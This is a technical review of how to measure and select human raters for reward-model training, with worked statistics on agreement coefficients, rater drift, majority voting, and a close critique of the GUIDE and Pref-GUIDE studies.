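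Raters may also change their answers because they have improved. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels people gave to the same texts before and after a labelling project, and someone who learned from the work should answer some items differently the second time. Labels that are too stable can even be suspicious. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), Shvets had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. Shvets argues that supposedly human labels as stable as the segment boundaries may have come from a language model. The study used only one expert and three texts, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

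Having raters repeat judgments also costs money. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* warns that longer sessions make people more careless and distractible, so a long enough consistency test can make raters less consistent.

### Agreement with other raters

Many projects give the same items to several people and compute how often their judgements match. This raw figure is hard to interpret because people sometimes agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that:

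$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and below 0 when they agree less than that.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each mark the same ten items as 0 or 1. The table shows how many items received each pair of marks.

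| | Owen marks 0 | Owen marks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg marks 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
| Meg marks 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

They disagree on four items of ten, so $D_o = 0.4$. Together they used 14 zeros and 6 ones. Two marks drawn at random from those twenty differ with probability

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 14 \times 6}{20 \times 19} = 0.442$$

Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.4/0.442 = 0.095$. Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, but random marks in the same proportions would agree on about 56%.

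The gap can be much larger when one answer is rare. Suppose two raters look at 100 clips of a poorly trained agent, and each marks three clips as good, but never the same ones. They agree on 94 clips, so $D_o$ is 0.06, but $D_e$ is only 0.058, which makes alpha −0.03. If each had marked half the clips as good and they had still agreed on 94, alpha would be 0.88. A reward model needs to learn which clips are good, and the first pair's ratings contain no shared information about that.

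Other coefficients treat rare answers differently. Gwet's AC1, for example, is 0.94 for the same 94 matches and six misses. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) uses AC1 but warns that a high value on rare labels may show only that raters agree on when a label is absent.

Alpha also handles missing ratings, more than two raters, and ordered scales, where it counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. The result depends on how the scale is treated. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers and values from 1 to 5, alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as unordered labels, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as quantities. Alpha also depends on which items are included. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a test set for reward models, reports an alpha of 0.70 and discarded 15% of its samples because raters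 could not agree on them. If alpha was computed after this removal, it overstates how well the raters agreed on the full set.

The same formula measures how well a rater agrees with their own earlier answers. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who labelled news texts twice scored about 0.80, and the language model GPT-4o scored 0.93. The model was more consistent, but these scores do not measure how often either was right.

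Whether peer agreement identifies the best rater depends on whether the other raters make the same mistakes. Suppose one rater is right on 95% of two-way choices, the others are right on 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The expert agrees with any other rater 59% of the time, while two weak raters agree with each other 52% of the time, so the expert ranks first by a small margin. Now suppose four of five raters misjudge every clip of the locked door, which appears in 30% of pairs, and the five make no other mistakes. Each of the four agrees with the other raters 92.5% of the time on average. The fifth rater is always right but agrees with the others only 70% of the time, and so ranks last.

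Liu, Steyvers and Ihler note that methods that score workers by agreement assume that most workers are correct. They say that when this assumption holds, the scores can be almost as good as scores based on the true answers.

Disagreement by itself doesn't show who is wrong. In the stigma study, agreement fell to 39% in the round when a new rater joined two returning ones. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of the items, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%. The newcomer may have been careless, or may have noticed things that the other two had learned to overlook. Disagreement also doesn't show that individual raters are inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people compared responses on a five-point scale, and no repeated judgement moved by more than one point. However, the correlation between different people was only 0.47 for overall judgements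 and 0.45 for meaning. The raters seem to have applied fairly steady standards that differed from person to person.

### Ratings against rankings

Raters' answers can change with the form of the question, so a check made with one form may not apply to another. Bansal and colleagues studied this in 2023 using responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen people scored single responses from 1 to 7, while thirteen others compared the same responses in pairs and could answer "equal". The researchers combined three people's judgements for each item, turned the scores into preferences, and compared the two sets of preferences on 500 pairs.

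Ratings and rankings matched on only 41% of the pairs. In 45%, one gave a tie and the other a winner, and in the remaining 14% they gave opposite winners.

Because different people answered the two kinds of question, some of the mismatch must be ordinary disagreement between people. A rough measure of that disagreement comes from Bansal and colleagues' comparison of one person's rankings with the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring the match between ratings and rankings in the same way gives 63.1%, so changing both the people and the question produced about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. However, two groups of three should agree better than one person and a group, so the question may still have had some effect.

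The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo both rated and ranked the responses in 42,000 pairs, and its ratings and rankings matched on 42% of them. This evidence is cleaner because differences between people can't explain the mismatches. The ratings and rankings favored opposite responses in 9% of pairs, and most of the other mismatches occurred because the model gave many responses the same score.

The form of the question also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They measured how often people preferred these picks to a stronger model's answers. When people compared answers in pairs, the reward model trained on rankings raised this win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers one at a time, the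 gains were 4.3 and 5.0. This 0.7-point difference is too small to show that the ratings model was better, but the rankings model no longer had a clear lead.

A project that trains on pairwise preferences should test its raters on pairs, because a rater who seems inconsistent when scoring clips may only lack a fixed scale. The same rater may be consistent when comparing two clips side by side.

### Ability tests taken beforehand

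An ability test measures people before they rate anything. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, gave the raters in GUIDE a set of cognitive tests. The researcher scores each person and ranks them. The test takes no rating time and works even for tasks with no correct answers.

An ability test measures the person rather than their ratings. Someone with excellent spatial memory can still misread the instructions, lose interest after five minutes or have trouble with the mouse. The test is more useful the more strongly its scores correlate with rating accuracy. In the example of fifty raters above, scores on the 40 checked items correlate at about 0.57 with true accuracy, and the fifteen chosen raters average 73%, compared with 70% for the whole group. An ability test with a correlation of 0.3 would pick fifteen people who average just under 72%.

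The evidence that personal traits predict good rating is weak. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent from demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures, but these explained almost none of the variation. A test of some relevant ability might still predict accuracy, which they were not trying to predict. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler cite earlier findings that workers' estimates of their own reliability are much worse than estimates based on agreement with others. Being good at the task may not be enough to make someone a good rater either. In experiments by Cruz and colleagues, the simulated adviser that performed better at the task was the worse teacher.

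A qualification round of real rating tasks is closer to the job. Bansal and colleagues showed candidates some solved examples and then gave them such a round. The round compares a candidate's answers with reference answers on a few tasks, so it has the same sampling error as any other comparison that short. On ten pairs, the score of a rater with 75% accuracy has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

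## Training with the fifteen highest-scoring raters and with all fifty

Each rater in the GUIDE study trained a separate agent, and the "top 15" and "all 50" results are averages over those agents. The study can therefore show whether people who do well on ability tests train better agents than people in general, but not whether fifteen good raters are more useful than fifty mixed ones when a project combines their ratings. That question comes up only in Pref-GUIDE, where Ji and Chen reused the same recordings and combined them in several ways.

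### Fifty raters and their agents

Zhang and colleagues paid each person $20 for a session and asked them only to assess how well the agent was doing. In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball, when it starts to curve and in which direction, and earns a point for each pin it knocks down over ten rolls. Find Treasure is the maze game described earlier. In Hide-and-Seek, the agent chases an opponent through a similar maze, and a simple program moves the opponent away whenever the agent comes close. An episode in either maze lasts at most 15 seconds. People rated for five minutes in Bowling and for ten minutes in each maze.

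People need time to see a move and respond to it, so the program attached each rating to what the agent had been doing 2 seconds earlier in Bowling and 1 second earlier in the mazes. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system themselves, then used them for everyone. Ratings arrived about twice a second, so if someone reacts half a second more slowly than the researchers did, each of their ratings is attached to the step after the one they had in mind. A slower rater may therefore supply wrong labels even if they judge the agent well.

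After the rating period, the reward model replaced the human rater. Zhang and colleagues support this step with a few examples. For an unseen maze clip that ended at the treasure, the model predicted ratings between 0.17 and 0.28, and for another that did not, between −0.41 and −0.27. The predictions separated the good clip from the bad one but varied little between the steps within each clip. A hand-written reward ranged from 0.62 to 4.70 across the steps of the good clip.

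The researchers compared GUIDE with DDPG, the same learning algorithm trained on the game's reward alone, and with a version of Deep TAMER they adapted to these games. In Bowling, all three methods did about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's, and it reached DDPG's level in half the training time. GUIDE's average over all fifty raters was still well above DDPG's and up to 40 points above Deep TAMER's.

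Agents trained by the top fifteen raters did better than the average over all fifty. They also came closer to agents trained on a reward that experts had written by hand with full knowledge of the game, which the researchers treated as an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no figure for the gap. Because the average over all fifty includes the top fifteen, the curves understate the difference between the top fifteen and the other thirty-five. For example, if the top fifteen beat the average of all fifty by 7 points, they would beat the other thirty-five by 10.

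### Which tests predicted a better agent

Before rating anything, each person took six short tests of six trials each.

| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Line up a ball with a target on the other side of the screen |
| Reflex | Click as soon as the screen turns from yellow to green |
| Theory of behaviour | Watch a moving ball, then predict where it will be one second after it restarts |
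| Mental rotation | Find the one piece of three that no rotation will turn into the target piece |
| Mental fitting | Find the one piece of three that fits the target piece |
| Spatial mapping | Watch an agent move through a maze with a narrow view, then pick out that maze from three |

Mental rotation and mental fitting best predicted how well a person's agents did overall. People with faster reflexes tended to get better results in Hide-and-Seek. The researchers think this is because the game changes quickly, so a fast reaction keeps each rating close to the step it refers to. If so, the reflex test measures timing more than judgement, and setting a separate delay for each person might partly make up for slow reactions.

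Scores on the mental rotation test are noisy because it has only six trials. A person who guesses on every item has a one-in-three chance of getting each one right, and will get at least four of the six right about one time in ten. The overall score should be less noisy because it combines the tests.

Zhang and colleagues report a significant correlation between people's rank on the tests and their agents' performance, with a Pearson coefficient of 7.522 and a p-value of 0.001. A Pearson coefficient can't exceed 1, but the preprint and the conference version both print this number. Moving the decimal point doesn't give a coefficient that matches the p-value. With fifty people, a coefficient of 0.7522 would give a p-value below one in a billion, and 0.07522 would give one of about 0.6. The printed figure may be the slope of a regression line, which can take any value.

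If the p-value is right, the true correlation between raters' test scores and their agents' performance is about 0.45, so the scores would account for a fifth of the variation in performance. Agents trained by the top fifteen raters would perform, on average, about half a standard deviation better than those trained by all fifty. In a random pair of raters, the one with the higher test score would have trained the better agent about 65% of the time. That is a useful gain from a short test, but many low scorers would still train better agents than many high scorers. The direction of the effect can be trusted, but its size is a guess based on one p-value.

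*CREW* (2024), which describes the software platform behind these games, reports a study from the same laboratory with fifty people, the same six tests and the same three games, but with agents that learned using the adapted Deep TAMER. The top fifteen again trained better agents than the average of all fifty, most clearly in Find Treasure, where the correlation with test scores was significant at the 1% level. Theory of behaviour, mental rotation and mental fitting scores each predicted success in that game, and reflex scores predicted success in Hide-and-Seek.

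The researchers removed outlying scores before computing these correlations and left out spatial mapping because nearly everyone did equally well on it. They compared five test scores and an overall score with scores on three games and a total, which gives 24 correlations. About one of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. *CREW* reports eight significant correlations, too many to attribute to chance alone, although the eight overlap heavily. The researchers decline to draw a general conclusion. The fifty people may be partly or wholly the same as GUIDE's, so the two results may not be independent.

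Neither study shows why high scorers trained better agents. They may have judged the agent's moves more accurately. They may also have been more alert that day or more used to video games, either of which would help with both taking the tests and using the mouse. Neither study checked the ratings against a correct answer or measured how consistent each person was.

### Did the raters' standards drift?

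Ji and Chen started from the idea that a person's standard shifts during a session. At first, the person praises the agent for wandering around the maze. Later, the person expects it to head for the treasure and gives the same wandering a minus.

To test this, Ji and Chen ran the images from each clip through DINO, a pretrained image network. They then used t-SNE to place similar clips close together on a flat map, and coloured each clip by its rating. For most of the fifty raters, neighbouring points had different colours, meaning that similar clips had received different ratings, though the mixing was less obvious in Bowling. For one rater, they also picked eight clips from each game and paired each with the nearest clip on the map that came at least 100 steps (about 50 seconds) earlier or later. The paired clips looked almost the same but had very different ratings.

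These maps are good evidence of inconsistency but much weaker evidence of drift, because they leave out the order of the ratings. Over ten minutes, a rater whose standard rises might give the same move +0.6, +0.3, 0 and −0.3, while a careless rater with a fixed standard might give it 0, +0.6, −0.3 and +0.3. The map would show the same four colours for both. A better test would plot the difference between two ratings of similar clips against the time between them. If the difference grows with time, the rater's standard is drifting; if it is as large for clips a few seconds apart as for clips five minutes apart, the rater is only noisy. Ji and Chen don't report such a plot, although their recordings would allow one.

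Similar-looking clips may also differ in the one respect the rater cares about, such as whether the agent is moving towards the treasure or away from it. Nothing in particular makes an image network distinguish between the two.

Other work still makes drift plausible. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people rated the same step of a virtual dog differently after seeing the dog behave well or badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes diminishing returns, in which people stop praising good behaviour once the agent has settled into it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, adds that people tend to reward improvement on what the agent can already do, and so treats their feedback as an advantage rather than an ordinary reward. On this account, a falling rating isn't a mistake, and discarding "inconsistent"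 raters might remove people who were paying close attention to the agent's progress.

### Comparing only ratings made close together

Pref-GUIDE Individual, the simpler of Ji and Chen's two methods, avoids the drift by comparing ratings only with their neighbours in time. Suppose a rating is the sum of what the rater thinks of the clip, $u$, a slowly moving standard, $b$, and random error, $\varepsilon$:

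$$f_i = u(\tau_i) + b(t_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

For two clips $A$ and $B$, the difference is

$$f_A - f_B = \left[u(A) - u(B)\right] + \left[b(t_A) - b(t_B)\right] + \left[\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B\right]$$

If the standard moves steadily by 0.8 over a ten-minute session, the middle term can reach 0.8 for clips from opposite ends of the session, but it stays below 0.01 for clips within 5 seconds of each other.

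The program takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about 5 seconds, and compares the rated clips in all 45 possible pairs. The clip with the higher rating counts as preferred. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), the program records a tie and labels the pair 0.5. Clips rated 0.50 and 0.44 would tie, and both would beat a clip rated 0.20. The window then moves forward by one rating. At the end, the program fits a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

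Ten minutes of rating produces about 1,200 ratings, which form 10,755 different pairs. Reusing the ratings this way adds no new judgements, although Ji and Chen count it as a way to create more training data. A single slip of the mouse can spoil up to 18 pairs, so the errors in these pairs are not independent, and the earlier formulas for the value of a label can't be applied to each pair separately.

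The windows also discard some information. The program never compares a clip from the second minute with one from the ninth, so the reward model can relate them only through clips that resemble both. Some raters may also express most of their judgement through slow movements of the mouse, holding it near +0.5 through a good attempt and near −0.5 through a bad one, with small jitters. Squared-error regression on these ratings would learn which attempts were good. But comparisons within a 5-second window from a single attempt would reflect only the jitters, and the tie rule removes only those smaller than 0.1.

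Ji and Chen tested both parts of the method on the top fifteen raters. The agents did noticeably worse when they drew pairs from the whole session instead of from short windows, and also did worse when they removed the tie rule. The first result fits with drift, but it would also appear if clips from the same few seconds are easier to compare because they come from the same attempt at the same maze.

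### Fifty reward models and one vote each

The other method, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines raters. The raters could not vote on clips directly, because each had watched a different agent and no two had rated the same clips, so Ji and Chen had the reward models vote instead. They first trained one model per rater with the Individual method. Then, for each pair of clips, every model gave one point to the clip with the higher predicted reward, or half a point to each if the predictions were nearly equal. The label for the pair is the share of points that went to $A$, and a final reward model learns from these labels.

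Two steps reduce the effect of noisy ratings. Each reward model averages out some of its rater's random errors. The vote then counts only which clip the model prefers, so that clip still earns a full point when noise has shrunk the gap between the model's predictions. A model that learned almost nothing from poor ratings may make nearly equal predictions for the two clips in most pairs, and its half-points then pull the label towards 0.5. The harm comes from models that confidently prefer the wrong clip, and if most of the models do so, the consensus label is wrong too.

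The label for each pair is the share of the fifty models that score clip $A$ higher, so it reflects the size of the majority as well as the winner. If 40 models score $A$ higher, the label is 0.8, and the final model fits it best with a reward gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. If 26 do, the label is 0.52 and the gap is 0.08. A plain majority vote would label both pairs 1 and push both gaps as wide as training allows. However, the share doesn't measure how much better $A$ is, since the label is still 1 if all fifty models score $A$ only slightly higher.

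Ji and Chen looked at a few of the resulting labels from Find Treasure. The models ranked an agent that explored the maze above one that stalled near its starting point, and an agent that approached a visible treasure above one that moved away. They were evenly split when both agents explored about equally. These judgements are sensible, as they should be on such easy pairs.

### What each comparison found

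Every agent continued training with its new reward model for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. Ji and Chen averaged each result over five random seeds and plotted the scores as curves.

| Comparison | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual against GUIDE | Top 15 | Individual better in all three games |
| Individual against GUIDE | All 50 | Individual slightly worse in Find Treasure |
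| Voting against both | Top 15 and all 50 | Voting best in both groups, with similar scores in each |
| Voting against the hand-written reward | Top 15 and all 50 | Voting better in both mazes |
| Soft votes against a majority vote | Top 15 | Soft votes better in all three games |
| Soft votes against one model trained on pooled data | Top 15 | Pooled model better in Bowling, soft votes better in both mazes |

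The paper contradicts itself on the last row. It reports in the discussion of the results that pooling did better in Bowling, but states in the chart's caption that soft votes won consistently.

In Find Treasure, Individual did better than GUIDE with the top fifteen raters but slightly worse across all fifty. Since the top fifteen make up 30% of the overall average, Individual must have trailed GUIDE among the other thirty-five by more than the overall gap. For example, if Individual raised the top group's success rate by 10 points and lowered the overall average by 1, it lowered the average of the other thirty-five by nearly 6.

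Converting ratings to local comparisons therefore helped with some raters and hurt with others. Ji and Chen attribute this to bias and noise in low-quality raters' ratings. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same ratings did less harm under GUIDE's squared-error regression. Raters who showed approval mainly through slow mouse movements would produce this pattern. So would raters who reacted late or irregularly, because their ratings would be roughly right over half a minute but wrong from one second to the next.

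Voting outperforms the pooled model even though both use every rating. Ji and Chen attribute this to conflicting labels for similar clips in the pooled data. But conflicting labels alone needn't harm a Bradley-Terry model, which fits the share of choices that went to each clip, much as the soft vote does. How much influence each rater has may matter more. Suppose two raters like exploration and a third wrongly prefers an agent that stands still. The third rater's agent learns to stand still, so that rater's recording contains far more clips of standing still than the other two recordings do. Most of the pooled labels about standing still therefore come from the rater who is wrong about it, whereas in a vote that rater has only one vote of three. A drawback of voting is that each model has to score behaviour that its own rater may hardly have seen.

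Bowling is a simple game with short, similar clips, so these imbalances should be smaller there, and a single model trained on fifty times as much data may do better. This is a guess, since Ji and Chen don't explain the exception.

The win over the hand-written reward is less surprising than it seems, because that reward may not be the best possible one over an hour. Experts wrote it from distances and explored area, and it served as an upper limit for GUIDE in a twenty-minute run. Voting also had the advantage of starting from agents that people had already coached.

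### What the winning votes show

To find out whether the high scorers were deciding the votes, Ji and Chen divided the raters by test score into a top 15, a middle 20 and a bottom 15, and counted each group's share of the votes for the winning clip. For comparison, the last column of the table below gives the shares that would result if the groups' models had voted for the winning clip 75%, 70% and 65% of the time.

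| Group | Share of raters | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-Seek | At 75%, 70% and 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.78% | 29.85% | 30.96% | 32.1% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.22% | 40.38% | 40.08% | 40.0% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.00% | 29.77% | 28.96% | 27.9% |

They conclude that no group dominated and that the final labels reflect a balance of all the raters. The shares do track the size of each group, but they would do so under almost any circumstances. If group $g$ makes up a fraction $w_g$ of the raters and sides with the winner at a rate $a_g$, its share of the winning votes is

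$$\frac{w_g a_g}{\sum_h w_h a_h}$$

If the top, middle and bottom groups side with the winner 75%, 70% and 65% of the time, the top group supplies $0.225/0.70$, or 32.1%, of the labels that side with the winner. That is only about 2 points above its 30% share of the raters, despite the 10-point gap between the top and bottom groups. The gap would be large if siding with the winner meant being right, because on close pairs a label from a rater who is right 75% of the time is worth nearly three labels from one who is right 65% of the time.

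If the models agreed with the majority 70% of the time on average, the published shares imply rates of about 72% for the top group and 68% for the bottom group in Hide-and-Seek, about 72% and 70% in Bowling, and 69.7% and 69.5% in Find Treasure. The table therefore rules out a large gap in how often the groups agreed with the majority.

But agreement with the majority isn't the same as accuracy, because a model loses winning votes when it is right about a pair that most of the others get wrong. Easy pairs also make any difference between models look smaller, because nearly every model gets them right, and the pairs that matter to the agent may be few.

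The Find Treasure results are puzzling. The groups' models produced almost identical votes in this game, yet *CREW* found the clearest benefit from high test scores there, and Individual did worse once the low scorers were added. The groups may have differed mainly on a few important pairs, or part of the difference between their agents may not have come from the reward models.

### Where the agents started

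When the reward models took over, each agent resumed from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its network and stored experience. Its own rater had already trained it for five or ten minutes, so the agents of the top fifteen raters began the second phase ahead. An agent that already often finds the treasure also collects more useful experience, so its lead can persist or grow even if all agents receive identical rewards.

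Differences in the agents' success rates at the handover affect any comparison between the groups. Suppose the top fifteen's agents succeed 60% of the time at the handover and everyone else's 45%, and both groups then improve by 20 points. The top fifteen finish 15 points ahead, although their reward models were no better. Comparisons of two methods within one group are safer, because both methods start from the same checkpoints. The findings that Individual beats GUIDE with the top fifteen and that soft votes beat majority votes therefore don't have this problem.

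Swapping the reward models would better test whether they caused the difference. If agents from low scorers' checkpoints improved faster with high scorers' reward models, and agents from high scorers' checkpoints improved more slowly with low scorers' models, the cause would have to be the models. The models might still differ for reasons other than the raters' judgement, because a person who happened to get a slow-learning agent saw fewer good moves to rate, which gave their reward model less to learn from.

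### Who voted in the top-15 comparison

Voting did about equally well with the fifteen highest-scoring raters and with all fifty. This result bears most directly on the choice between the two groups, but its meaning depends on who voted, and the paper gives two answers to that question.

The pseudocode for Voting loops over every rater's model without dropping any, and Ji and Chen set the number of models at 50. Read literally, this means that all fifty models voted in both conditions and that "top 15" refers only to the agents whose scores Ji and Chen averaged. In their discussion, however, they write that the reward model performs similarly "whether trained on just the Top 15 or on all 50 evaluators", which implies a separate run with only fifteen voters.

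If all fifty raters voted in both conditions, similar scores would be expected, since every agent trained on rewards from the same raters. The result would then show that agents from weaker starting points can catch up when they get a good reward, but it would not show whether the number or quality of voters matters. If only the top fifteen voted in one of the conditions, the result would be more interesting, because it would mean that the thirty-five lower-scoring raters neither helped nor harmed the consensus much.

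The pseudocode is the more specific description and favours the literal reading, but it may leave out a detail. Until someone checks the code or repeats the run, the comparison can't support a claim that either group, the fifteen selected voters or the mixed fifty, does as well as the other.

Even a confirmed run with fifteen voters would not separate the effect of having fewer voters from the effect of their higher test scores. That would take at least one more condition, with fifteen voters drawn at random. If the random fifteen did as well as the top fifteen, choosing voters by test score would not have improved the vote. If all fifty did better than the random fifteen but only as well as the top fifteen, adding voters and choosing better ones would both help, and the next question would be how good an extra rater has to be to improve the vote.

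### Replications and follow-ups

There seems to be no independent replication of GUIDE or Pref-GUIDE. *CREW* comes closest, but it is from the same laboratory and covers only the link between raters' test scores and their agents' performance. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a related method that estimates how reliable each rater is, combines their feedback accordingly, and requests feedback only where the agent is unsure what to do. But its experiments use simulated feedback, so they don't test whether the results from these fifty people hold for others.

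Researchers could rerun the comparison without new raters, because Ji (2025), *Pref-GUIDE Dataset*, provides a 31-gigabyte archive of the training checkpoints, with a link to the code and a licence that lets anyone reuse the archive. They could give the vote to the top fifteen, the bottom fifteen or a random fifteen, and start all the agents from the same checkpoints. They could also use the same recordings to measure consistency directly, instead of using the test scores, by checking how differently each person rated similar clips a few seconds apart and several minutes apart.

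## Keeping only the best raters

A rater's edge is their accuracy minus their error rate. Adding a rater to an equal vote improves it if their edge is more than about half the group's average edge. If the current raters are each right 80% of the time, their edge is 0.6, so a new rater needs an edge of about 0.3, or an accuracy of about 65%. A project that keeps only its best raters can therefore lose clearly weaker raters who would still have improved the result.

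### Where the bar comes from

Count each right vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1, so that the majority is right when the total is above zero. If $n$ raters have an average edge of $\bar e$, the total averages $n\bar e$. If their errors are independent and each vote has variance $v$, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{nv}$. The ratio of the two measures how safely the total stays above zero:

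$$R_n = \frac{n\bar e}{\sqrt{nv}}$$

A new rater with edge $e$ changes the ratio to

$$R_{n+1} = \frac{n\bar e + e}{\sqrt{(n+1)v}}$$

This is larger than $R_n$ when

$$1 + \frac{e}{n\bar e} > \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}} \approx 1 + \frac{1}{2n}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad e > \frac{\bar e}{2}$$

Adding a sixteenth rater to a group of fifteen makes the total vote about 3% noisier, regardless of the rater's skill. A rater as good as the others would also raise the average total by nearly 7%, so one with half their edge would just make up for the added noise.

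The derivation gives every vote the same variance. That is nearly true on close pairs, where even careful raters split almost evenly. When a pair has an obvious right answer, weaker raters' votes also vary more than strong raters' votes, which raises the bar. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, give an exact formula for adding two voters. If both have accuracy $r$, it reads

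$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{old}} + r^2 P_{-} - (1-r)^2 P_{+}$$

Here $P_-$ is the probability that the old group is wrong by a single vote, and $P_+$ the probability that it is right by a single vote. Two more votes can overturn the result only in those cases, and only if both newcomers are right or both are wrong. In an odd-sized group whose members all have accuracy $p$, $P_+$ is $p/(1-p)$ times as large as $P_-$, so the newcomers help when

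$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^2 > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Raters who are right 80% of the time have 4 to 1 odds of being right, so the newcomers need odds better than 2 to 1, which means an accuracy above 67%. The two rules differ noticeably only in very accurate groups.

| Accuracy of the group's members | Bar on close pairs (half the edge) | Bar on obvious pairs (exact) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 55% |
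| 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 65% | 67% |
| 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 95% | 73% | 81% |

The exact rule adds raters two at a time because adding one rater to an odd-sized group makes ties possible. Fifteen raters with 80% accuracy each reach the right majority on 99.58% of pairs. Adding a sixteenth with 75% accuracy lowers this to 99.53% if ties are settled by a coin flip. Adding a seventeenth, also with 75% accuracy, raises it to 99.68%. A project that tests one extra rater at a time could wrongly conclude that neither is worth adding.

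Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* gives an example in which adding weaker voters lowers accuracy. Two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. An equal vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, so following either of the best two would be better.

A larger group of raters can make up for a moderate lack of skill. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reviews results that go back to Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority of equally skilled voters becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided that each is right more than half the time. One theorem gives the number of weaker voters needed to match a smaller group of stronger ones. By that formula, the majority vote of fifteen raters who are each right 80% of the time is as accurate as that of about 44 raters at 70%, 200 at 60%, or more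 than 5,000 at 52%. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives about 39 raters at 70% instead of 44.

### Two groups of fifty raters

Suppose a project has fifty raters, of whom fifteen are 80% accurate, twenty are 70% accurate and fifteen are 60% accurate. A second project also has fifteen raters who are 80% accurate, but its other thirty-five are only 52% accurate, barely better than guessing. The table compares the results when every rater in a group gets an equal vote. The third column uses the value of a label on a close pair, which is the square of the edge. The last column counts a tied vote as half an error.

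| Who votes | Average edge | Worth on a close pair, in perfect labels | Wrong majorities per 10,000 obvious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 in either project | 0.60 | 5.4 | 42 |
| First project, top 35 | 0.49 | 8.3 | 9 |
| First project, all 50 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 14 |
| Second project, all 50 | 0.21 | 2.2 | about 600 |

In the first project, using all fifty raters is much better than using only the top fifteen. The top thirty-five are the best choice, because the raters at 70% are good enough to improve on the top fifteen, but those at 60% are not quite good enough to improve on the top thirty-five. Including the weakest fifteen does little harm. In the second project, the top fifteen are far better than the whole group, since the other thirty-five add a lot of noise and almost no information.

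On close pairs, the top fifteen of fifty raters are better than the whole group only if their average edge is more than $\sqrt{50/15}$, or 1.83, times the average edge of all fifty. In the earlier example, the fifty raters average 70% accuracy, so the top fifteen would need to average 87%, but the true best fifteen average only 76%. One label from each of those fifteen is worth 4.1 perfect labels in total, compared with 8.0 for one label from each of the fifty. If a project picks its fifteen with a 40-item test, they average 73%, and their fifteen labels are worth only 3.2.

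These comparisons assume that dropping a rater means losing that rater's labels, as it did for Ji and Chen, who worked from finished recordings. A project that pays by the label can instead ask its best fifteen people to do all the labeling. Fifty labels from raters at 76% are worth 13.5 perfect labels, so using only the better raters is the better choice whenever the project can identify them and they have the time. The extra labels should cover new pairs, since a person who misjudged a pair once may well misjudge it again.

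A low score can also reflect too little data. Huang and colleagues found that most of the raters their method estimated to have very low reliability, below 0.4, had labelled only a few items. A rater who is 70% accurate will get at most two of five checked items right about one time in six. A cut-off that ignores the number of items will therefore remove many newcomers, including some good ones.

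### Keeping the most consistent translation raters

The calculations above use known accuracies, which real projects rarely have. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, selected raters by consistency instead and measured the effect on the trained system. Their task was translating TED talks from German into English. An earlier system for online shopping had failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users, which the researchers suspected were too unreliable.

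The researchers chose 400 pairs of translations with similar lengths but different quality. Sixteen students, all fluent in both languages, rated single translations from 1 to 5. Fourteen others compared the translations in pairs and could answer "no preference". Neither group had a correct translation to refer to. A quarter of the material appeared twice, always in different parts of the task, so the researchers could compare each person's first and second answers.

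The researchers then dropped raters whose consistency, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below a cut-off. For the 1-to-5 ratings, they first put each person's scores on a common scale, which by itself raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28. A cut-off of 0.49 kept eight of the sixteen people who gave these ratings, and a cut-off of 0.66 kept five of the fourteen who compared pairs.

| | Ratings, all 16 | Ratings, 8 kept | Pairs, all 14 | Pairs, 5 kept |
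|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average consistency (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Reward model's rank correlation with quality | 0.219 | 0.234 | 0.131 | 0.126 |

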